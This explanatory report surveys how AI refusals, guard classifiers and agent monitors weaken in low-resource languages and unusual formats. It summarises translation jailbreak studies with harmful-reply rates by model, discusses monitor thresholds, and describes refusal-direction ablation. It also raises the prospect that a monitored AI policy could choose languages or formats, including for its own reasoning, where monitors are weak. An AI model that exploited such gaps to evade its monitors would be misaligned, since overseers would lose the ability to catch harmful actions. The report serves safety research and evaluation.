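# Low-resource languages and unusual formats as gaps in AI safety monitoring

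## Monitors, languages and formats: the background

Companies that deploy AI models train them to refuse harmful requests and run separate systems, called monitors, that check the models' inputs and outputs. Both safeguards are developed mostly with English prose, but the models can handle dozens of languages and can read and write code, tables, images and many types of document. A safeguard can therefore work well on English prose and badly on Yoruba or a scanned page, even when the model can handle all three.

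Users could exploit a safeguard that is weaker in some languages or formats, and the AI system itself might be able to as well. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which raised the rate at which they got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Users can also end up in this gap without bad intentions, since millions of people write in these languages. The policy, meaning the AI model that does the work and that the monitor watches, also chooses words and file types at every step, and some monitors exist because developers cannot be sure that the policy pursues only the goals they gave it. There is much less evidence on whether a policy could exploit a monitor's weak spots than on whether a user could.

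### Three kinds of safeguard

The safeguard nearest to the user is the model's own refusal, which it learns in safety training. The model takes in the conversation so far and either answers or refuses. Researchers score this safeguard by the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, counted safe, unsafe and invalid replies, where invalid meant incoherent or unrelated to the question. Invalid replies matter in a language that the model handles badly, because a garbled answer does no harm but doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

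A guard classifier is a separate model that labels text or other content as safe or unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), is a fairly typical recent example. It receives a task description, a list of harm categories such as violence or leaks of personal data, and the dialogue. It then labels the user's latest message or the monitored model's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and gives the harm category. For replies, it also reports whether the model refused. Operators can choose a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe or a loose mode that counts it as safe. A second version scores the reply after each new token (a word or piece of a word), so the operator can stop the reply midway.

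Monitors of agents have more to read. An agent is a policy that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a mail client, a bank interface or a code editor. An agent guard checks each tool call before it runs. In the benchmark from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), the guard receives the user's instruction, the history of earlier thoughts, actions and tool outputs, and the agent's proposed next action, which it decides whether to allow or block. If a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, the guard would see the request, the bill as the agent opened it and the proposed transfer, and would have to judge whether the transfer serves the request. This differs from labelling a message because the same transfer could be fine in one task and theft in another.

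Other monitors score a longer stretch of an agent's work. *Back to Basics* (2026), which deals with agents that may secretly pursue a second goal, writes this as s = M(x, T′), where x is the user's task, T′ is the monitor M's view of the agent's actions and tool outputs, and s is a suspicion score. Runs that score above a threshold go to a human. The monitor's designers choose what the view includes. An action-only monitor, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it, uses commands, edits, test results and the finished product. A monitor of reasoning also gets the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. The monitor in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) scores a planned sequence of reasoning and actions from 0 to 100 before the agent carries it out.

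The language that matters differs between these safeguards. For a refusal, it is the language of the request, and for a guard classifier, it is the language of the content being classified. A single input to an agent monitor may contain a Turkish instruction, an English web page and a proposed action in code.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many speakers it has. Researchers have not agreed on how little. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found that the term could refer to scarce data, a shortage of speakers or experts, missing software, or political and economic neglect. AI safety researchers mostly use the term to mean scarce data, which they measure by resource class, share of the web or token count.

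Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) defined the classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted roughly 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Data available | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
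|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
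| 5 | The most of both | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 to 2 take in about 98% of the languages and some 2.3 billion speakers.

A language's share of the web usually means its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below that. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reproduces 2021 figures in which English makes up 46.3%. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), which relies on a separate survey of websites, puts only 38 of more than 7,000 languages above 0.1%.

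Token counts are the most direct measure. The collection that Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) present in *HPLT 3.0* holds 16 trillion tokens of English and 13 trillion tokens across nearly 200 other languages. For *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) pooled three public collections and got 258 million tokens of Yoruba. Both teams used the same tokenizer, so the counts are roughly comparable, with about 60,000 tokens of English for each token of Yoruba.

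If anything, such counts make the smaller languages look better supplied with text than they are. Oepen and colleagues report that in up to 25 of their datasets, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites. Fluent speakers who checked samples by hand estimated that between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian dataset was in another language, mostly Serbian.

A language can have more speakers than another and still be in a lower resource class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) puts Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Polish, with 40 million, in class 4. It puts Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, in class 1 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in class 3.

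The measures also disagree with one another. Deng and colleagues give Bengali 285 million native speakers but classify it as low-resource because of its small share of the web. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3, which Yong, Menghini and Bach treat as mid-resource. Demirkiran and Ernstberger use Turkish to represent mid-resource languages in their tests, but it is in class 4, which Yong, Menghini and Bach treat as high-resource. A single class can also include languages with very different amounts of data. Swahili and Yoruba are both in class 2, but Yu and colleagues found 2.92 billion tokens of Swahili, eleven times as many as of Yoruba. Comparing results across papers therefore requires the names of the languages, because authors define "low" and "mid" differently.

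### Formats, channels and coverage

Format is the form content takes, such as plain sentences, another script, an encoding, code, an image, audio or a type of document. For example, someone can write a flatbread recipe as a paragraph of English or Swahili, write it in Hindi with Latin letters, enter it in a spreadsheet, photograph a handwritten card or read it aloud into a phone. The recipe stays the same, but each version uses a different channel, meaning the combination of language and format.

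A change of script alone can cause errors in an automatic tool. The language detector behind HPLT 3.0 had no category for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled most of those documents as Bosnian and some as Croatian, which explains the odd Bosnian figure.

Coverage is the set of channels in which someone has shown a safeguard to work at a stated level. It grows slowly because each combination of language and format is a separate channel. Ten languages in ten formats make a hundred channels, and a test on plain text in ten languages covers only ten of them. Coverage is also narrower than a list of supported languages. The Qwen Team lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, but thirteen languages account for about 95% of its 1.19 million training examples, with Chinese and English making up nearly half of the total. The other languages share the remaining 55,000 or so examples. The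 classifier may still do well in many of them because its underlying model is multilingual, but only a test in each language can establish that.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Two rates describe how a monitor does on a test set. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Many papers on guard classifiers report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

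F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Say a guard classifier faces 1,100 messages in each of three languages, 100 of them harmful and 1,000 harmless.

| | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 40 | 90% | 4% | 69% | 0.78 |
| Language A | 60 | 40 | 60% | 4% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Language B | 90 | 110 | 90% | 11% | 45% | 0.60 |

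F1 drops to 0.60 in both other languages, for opposite reasons. The classifier misses four in ten harmful messages in language A, while in language B it catches as many as in English but flags almost three times as many harmless ones. F1 also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless messages. If there were 100,000 harmless messages instead of 1,000, recall and the false positive rate for English would stay the same, but F1 would fall to about 0.04 because there would be 4,000 false alarms and only 90 correct flags.

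Published F1 scores also depend partly on how developers choose to report them. On ToxicChat, an English benchmark of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The team's headline average uses the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to pick one.

Reporting only one of the two rates is worse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that, if only false positives are counted, the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that hardly ever flags anything in a language will have a very low false positive rate there.

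When a monitor returns a score s, the choice of threshold q trades false alarms against missed harmful runs. *Back to Basics* fixes a tolerable false positive rate α, sets q on harmless runs to match it, and looks for the monitor with the highest recall, Pr(s > q | harmful), subject to a false positive rate Pr(s > q | harmless) ≤ α. If the harmless runs used to set the threshold are all in English, it delivers α only in English. If scores run higher on Amharic text, harmless work in Amharic will set off more alarms than the operator planned for. Lower scores would let more harmful runs go undetected.

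Test sets are often small enough that a percentage point means a handful of cases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark has 868 safe steps and 352 unsafe ones, so a percentage point of recall is three or four unsafe steps.

### Who chooses the channel

Deng and colleagues divide their tests into "unintentional" cases, where a person writes in Bengali because that is their language, and "intentional" cases, where a person picks a language in the hope of getting round a refusal. The user chooses the channel in both cases. The user's language is also what varies in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests. They translated the user's instruction and kept every tool call, tool output and label identical to the byte, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from the language of the request. Most published evidence concerns user-chosen channels like these. A policy-chosen channel is one that the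 AI model chooses, such as the language of its chain of thought, the format of a file it saves or the wording of a message to another agent.

Results for users do not automatically carry over to policies. A policy that receives a request in a low-resource language only has to understand it, whereas a policy that switched to such a language would have to do its own work in it, perhaps badly. It would also need some idea of where the monitor is weak. However, although an average over languages is informative about the protection that ordinary users get, only the weakest channel counts when a person or policy is free to choose. The monitor's evidence changes too. When an instruction arrives in Turkish, the guard can still judge a harmful tool call in its usual form, but a policy that changed the language of its reasoning would change the text that a monitor checks for signs of trouble.

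## How far refusals weaken in low-resource languages

Two studies from 2023 set the expectations that later work has tested. In one of them, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They classified each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. Their headline result was that GPT-4 engaged with 79% of the instructions in at least one of four low-resource languages. That figure is based on four tries per instruction, whereas the English figure of just under 1% is based on one. The rate for any single low-resource language was lower, and it varied a great deal between languages.

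| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

If success in one low-resource language were unrelated to success in another, at least one of the four languages would work for 84% of the instructions. The observed figure was 79%, so the instructions that got through in different languages overlapped only a little more than they would by chance. This is why being able to choose the language helped an attacker so much.

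GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but it also gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong, because its weaker command of the language left two thirds of its replies unclear. Often it just identified the language or translated the text into English. Excluding these unclear replies, it engaged 86% of the time in Hmong and 76% in Zulu, and refused the rest.

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set that several later studies reuse. It has 315 English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT's rate averaged 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's averages were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%, respectively. For both models, the rate was about three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource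 ones.

With ChatGPT, however, Bengali accounts for much of the difference. The low-resource group consists of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Bengali's rate was 28.3%, while the other two must have averaged about 8%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's results depend less on Bengali, at 12.7% against about 9% for the other two. Even in 2023, then, the amount of training data in a language was only a rough guide to how well refusals would hold up.

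### Single requests to newer models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the prompts in any language: 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They concluded that translating a single request is no longer enough to get past refusals. Longer conversations drew harmful replies far more often, in English as well as in the African languages.

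The single-request result is based on 47 prompts, so DeepSeek's 17.4% amounts to eight of them. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated the prompts, translated each one back into English, and compared it with the original on three automatic measures. They kept only prompts that scored at least one standard deviation above the average on all three. This filter removes many garbled requests, but it can't establish that a Zulu speaker would find the wording natural, and the prompts that pass may differ from the rest in other ways. English had the lowest harmful response rate for every model. Across all models, the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a sample this small could easily miss a real gap of a few percentage points. The models were also at least a generation old when the study appeared.

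The improvement since 2023 is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a harmful response rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. That cannot be the rate for plain translated requests, because the low-resource average of 14.9% and Bengali's 28.3% mean the Swahili rate was at most 16.5%. It fits the other half of the 2023 experiment, in which Deng and colleagues added an English instruction designed to defeat refusals. For plain translated requests, the rate probably fell from below 17% to below 10% for most models.

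A small test from September 2026 found a gap of similar size in Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Rates in the five languages ranged from 6.7% to 10.7%. No unsafe replies in 75 attempts is consistent with a true English rate of up to about 4%, so the gap could be as small as five points. A guard classifier labelled the replies, which adds some doubt because these classifiers can be less accurate outside English.

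### Whether the model understood the request

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension as well as refusals in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, because a model can seem safe when it has only failed to understand a request. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts with Nigerian settings, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and tested six models. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 replies, or 120 for each model in each language. The table gives the English figure first and the Yoruba figure second.

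| Model | Refused | Harmful reply | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% / 1% | 18% / 41% | 50% / 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% / 0% | 16% / 31% | 74% / 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% / 55% | 13% / 6% | 98% / 92% |
| Aya 101 | 5% / 0% | 60% / 25% | 68% / 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% / 0% | 34% / 11% | 82% / 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% / 1% | 13% / 1% | 99% / 8% |

Refusals almost vanished in Yoruba for every model except Gemini, but the effect on harmful replies differed. GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests and gave harmful replies to more than twice as many as in English. Qwen3 gave almost none, because it understood only 8% of its input. Judged by harmful replies alone, it would seem the safest model in Yoruba. Gemini understood nearly all of the requests and still refused more than half, so good comprehension does not have to mean fewer refusals. The paper's abstract contrasts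 refusal rates of "up to 69%" in English with 0% in Yoruba, but those figures come from different models. Gemini refused 69% of requests in English and 55% in Yoruba.

The results for Nigerian Pidgin support the same interpretation. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts. The share of its replies that were harmful rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Llama 3.3's share rose from 16% to 31% and Llama 3.1's from 34% to 46%, while Gemini's stayed level. A language that a model understands but has not learned to refuse in may therefore be a bigger problem than one it can barely read.

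GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, fewer than in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. In English, its refusal rate and comprehension score add up to nearly 100%, so the annotators may have treated many short refusals as giving no evidence of comprehension. That would lower the English score but have little effect on the Yoruba one, because GPT-4o mini hardly refused anything in Yoruba.

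Llama 3.1 8B was tested both here and in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, with opposite results. It did worse outside English in the September test, but better in Yoruba than in English in the Nigerian one. The non-English figures are close, at 7% to 11% in the September test and 11% in the Nigerian one, but the English baselines are 0% and 34%. Anyanwu and colleagues included many prompts about ethnic stereotypes and political rumours, which models refuse less readily than requests for dangerous instructions, and they used human annotators instead of a classifier. The size of a language gap therefore depends as much on the choice of prompts and judges in English as on how the model responds in the other language.

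*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) also found that a model's inability can be mistaken for safety, in this case in Hausa. The researchers tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts. Before any extra training, its refusal rate made it look very safe. After examining the replies, the researchers attributed this apparent safety to the model's limited ability to write Hausa and judged almost all of its refusals to be of low quality.

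In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much bleaker conclusion than Marx and Dunaiski. Their dataset, LoDNA, adds Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili versions to an English collection of prompts that models should refuse. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each prompt, then wrote a second version with the same harmful intent but with wording and references natural to their community. The team tested both versions on four families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

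Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce any of a set of standard refusal phrases, in English or the language of the prompt, rather than counting harmful replies. The average probability was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for localised ones. It was nearly 4% in Hausa and about 0.2% in the other three languages. They infer that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases.

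The measurement does not fully support that inference. A model can refuse in words that are not on the list or in an unexpected language, and the native speakers who read the replies saw frequent switches of language. The probabilities are also reported without English figures for comparison, so it is unclear how far they fall below the normal level. A reply without a refusal is not always harmful, either. The native speakers described replies with repeated phrases, copied prompts and corrupted Amharic script. But they also found cases where a model understood and complied, including a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that helped with a harmful request. The paper's other main evidence concerns signals inside the models, which are relevant to why refusals fail.

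LoDNA and the tests by Marx and Dunaiski contradict each other less than they first seem to, because they cover different models and measure different things. LoDNA measures the absence of standard refusals in small open models whose developers did not train them for safety in African languages, while Marx and Dunaiski measure the presence of harmful answers from commercial models. Both sets of results are consistent with models that seldom refuse in Twi or Xhosa but also seldom manage to give a useful harmful answer.

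### Separating the sources of failure

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences statistically, using far more data than anyone else. They tested 16 commercial models, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran each model at up to four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies as safe or unsafe, and the team excluded the 0.7% that were incoherent or missing. Two human evaluators checked 300 of the grades and agreed with at least 93% of them.

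The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board wants to know whether a pupil failed a question because the pupil was weak, because the question was hard or because the translated question was harder than the original. Here each model configuration plays the part of the pupil and each harmful request that of a question, with a safe reply as the correct answer:

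P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms in the first round bracket describe the model and those in the second describe the difficulty of the request. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to respond safely | 2.0 | 2.0 |
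| δ | The change in that ability for this model in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | The difficulty of the request in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | The extra difficulty of all requests in this language | 0 | 0.4 |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language | 0 | 1.0 |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In English, the expression inside σ is 1.5 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 2.25, which gives a 90% chance of a safe reply. In Swahili, it is 1.5 × (1.7 − 1.9) = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance. If τ were zero, the chance in Swahili would be 77%. So the model's weakness in Swahili and the general difficulty of the language lower the chance by about 14 percentage points, and something specific to this request lowers it by another 34. The developer should check the request before collecting more general Swahili training data. It might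 be mistranslated, or it might concern a kind of harm that the model recognises only in English.

The data alone cannot determine all these values, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ in that language by one would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages and held those prompts' τ values close to zero. For the remaining prompts, they assumed that most τ values are small and a few may be large. The estimates were stable when they split the data in half, but they depend on those 40 prompts being a fair reference point.

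To check whether the extra terms were useful, the team hid part of the data and used the fitted formula to predict it. They measured how often the predictions gave a randomly chosen safe reply a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The full formula scored 0.875 when they hid an entire language. When they hid an entire model family, it scored 0.834, below the 0.863 scored by a simple table of average rates for each prompt and language. The formula is therefore more useful for extending results to a new language than to a new developer's models.

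Request-specific effects mattered most in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the reference group were harder than in English, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve weapons or physical crimes such as theft, while gaps for discrimination were smaller. Models were also more likely in low-resource languages to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another, so a test that sends each request once will be noisier in those languages than in English.

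### Models that fail more in English

The expected pattern held for many of the GPT configurations, which often had their highest harmful response rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so these are not 22 independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, six of 16 models did worst in English.

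Grok had the largest differences. Its harmful response rate across all configurations was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% in the versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and 10.0% and 6.8% in the reasoning versions. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its reversal matters much less in practice.

Given the Yoruba results, Grok may have given fewer harmful replies in the other low-resource languages because it didn't understand the prompts. The team used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's replies in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding. It found them in 4.0% of the Javanese replies, 1.8% of the Swahili ones and fewer than 1% of the Bengali ones. After the team removed these replies, the harmful response rate was still highest in English, at 22.3%, compared with 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili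 and 12.5% in Bengali. The team also read 300 pairs of replies from the affected configurations and found detailed compliance in English paired with short refusals in the low-resource language.

A simple failure to understand the prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation for Grok's results. The check did not cover DeepSeek or Claude, because the team saw possible incomprehension only in Grok. It would also miss some partial misunderstandings, since any refusal counted as understanding. Writing ability might also contribute, because the grading scale treats a reply as worse the more usable detail it contains, so a model that writes vaguer or shorter answers in Javanese will look safer there.

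Another possible explanation is that the prompts work best in their original language. MultiJail began as an English collection, and slang or a threatening tone may be lost in translation. However, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English on XSafety, a test set that another group built differently. Those 22 included eight GPT configurations, and eight fewer Grok configurations than on MultiJail, so the reversal isn't limited to one company or one set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety, but they don't explain the mechanism.

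### Mistranslated requests and unreliable judges

All these comparisons assume that translation preserves the meaning of a request. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the translations, even though human translators had produced them. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling illegal drugs had become one about medicine. A model that answers a mistranslated question may be graded unsafe even though it was not asked the intended question.

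Translation quality, however, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a request in a given language. Its effect was concentrated in extreme cases. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps, and the car question alone produced seven of the 15 largest values, each in a different language. Someone who trained a model on the requests with the largest gaps would therefore spend part of the effort on faulty test items.

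Native speakers also examined 30 faultless translations with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. A request for someone's US Social Security number, for example, has no direct equivalent in some countries. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 original English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. In one, someone asks how to keep their own credit card details from being used by criminals. Refusing that question does not make a model safer, so small differences in MultiJail scores, including those from 2023, mean little.

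The people or models that grade replies can introduce errors about as large as the language gap. A joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from eight countries and the European Union illustrates this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The participating bodies had more than 6,000 prompts translated, and human annotators then decided whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and free of help with the harm in question.

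The average share of acceptable replies was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not identify which was which. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Mandarin and Japanese also scored below English, so the gap was not limited to languages with little data. For privacy, the order reversed, and English scored about 8 points below the best other language with one model and 14 points below with the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points within a category of harm, far more than languages typically differed from each other.

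The institutes also had a third model grade the same replies. Its grades differed from the human annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These figures are as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grading model tended to accept. Studies that rely on automatic grading may therefore miss some harmful replies, and more of them in some languages than in others. The joint test is also limited because it used one run per language and few annotators for most languages.

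### Agents

Refusals matter more when a model can act on a request. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents with harmful tasks in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The agents ran on Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which date from late 2025 and are among the newest models in any of these multilingual tests. An automated adversary had up to ten attempts at each task, and the researchers recorded how many it took before the agent complied.

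The hazard ratio for each language measures how likely the next attempt is to succeed against an agent that has resisted every attempt so far, relative to English. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice the risk. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). Five of the 18 comparisons showed a difference, where chance alone would produce about one. The differences do not follow the amount of data available, since Gemini was more vulnerable in French, which has plenty of text, and Qwen was less vulnerable in Telugu, which has little.

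Weak performance could have hidden a failure to refuse, so Talokar and colleagues also gave the agents harmless tasks. Scores out of 100 ranged from 74 to 79 across the languages for Qwen3-Next, from 70 to 78 for GPT-5.1 and from 73 to 76 for Gemini. General inability therefore cannot explain why the results on harmful tasks were so similar across languages. It may still have contributed to Qwen's low figure for Telugu. The researchers found runs in which the agent cooperated but used its tools imperfectly and did not achieve what the adversary wanted.

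The agent study's findings differ from earlier results for chatbots, but its models are also two years newer than the 2023 chatbots. Zhang and colleagues obtained mixed results with chat models about as new as these agents, so the change may come more from newer models than from tools. The agent study also included no African language. Qwen3-Next scored 76 on harmless tasks in Telugu against 79 in English, but Anyanwu and colleagues found that the related Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of requests in Yoruba. For agents, the similarity between languages has so far been shown only in languages the underlying model already handles well.

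## Why refusal fails to carry over between languages

A language model learns to understand text and to refuse harmful requests at different stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection in many languages, scripts and kinds of document. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English and a few other major languages. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that the model can therefore follow requests in forms that safety training never taught it to refuse, a problem they call mismatched generalisation.

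If Wei and colleagues are right, refusals should be weakest in languages and formats that a model understands well but that were rare in its safety training. The results for Nigerian Pidgin fit this, since several models understood it well and gave more harmful replies in it than in English. Wei and colleagues also sent harmful requests to two OpenAI models in an unusual text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo understood little of them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the requests and answered them. Its greater capability created the gap, which is one reason they doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem. However, they had no access to the training data, so they inferred the mismatch from the models' behaviour.

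Refusal carries over more easily to a translated request than to an encoded one, because models represent a sentence and its translation in partly similar ways. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training on English examples alone made several models' output less toxic in other languages too. The researchers could predict how well the training would carry over from how reliably a model's internal representations matched sentences with their translations. They tested no low-resource languages, because their tool for scoring toxicity did not cover any.

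Refusal seems to transfer less well to languages with less data, and the extent varies between models. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested two open models in other languages after safety training in high-resource languages only. Gemma 2 9B complied with 1.2% of one set of translated harmful prompts and Qwen3 8B with 5.9%. On MultiJail, Qwen3 complied with 23.4%. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), multilingual safety training improved safety in the languages it left out almost as much as in those it included. Refusal often carries over only in part, and a model's replies alone are not enough to determine where the transfer fails.

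### Two steps and one direction

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then respond to it by refusing. An unsafe answer in Zulu could come from a failure at either step. If the model does not recognise the harm, the developer has to improve its understanding of Zulu or of how people express harm in Zulu. A smaller adjustment might be enough if the model recognises the harm but still answers.

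Researchers try to tell the two apart by examining activations. As a model processes a request, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as the coordinates of a point. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the points for harmful and harmless English instructions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

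r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones gives a candidate for the refusal direction. Candidates were computed from 128 instructions of each kind, for every layer and for several token positions just after the instruction. The refusal direction is the candidate that had the strongest effect on refusals and the least effect on other behaviour.

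Researchers tested 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction in each model's activations that affects refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along this direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests. All the tests were in English.

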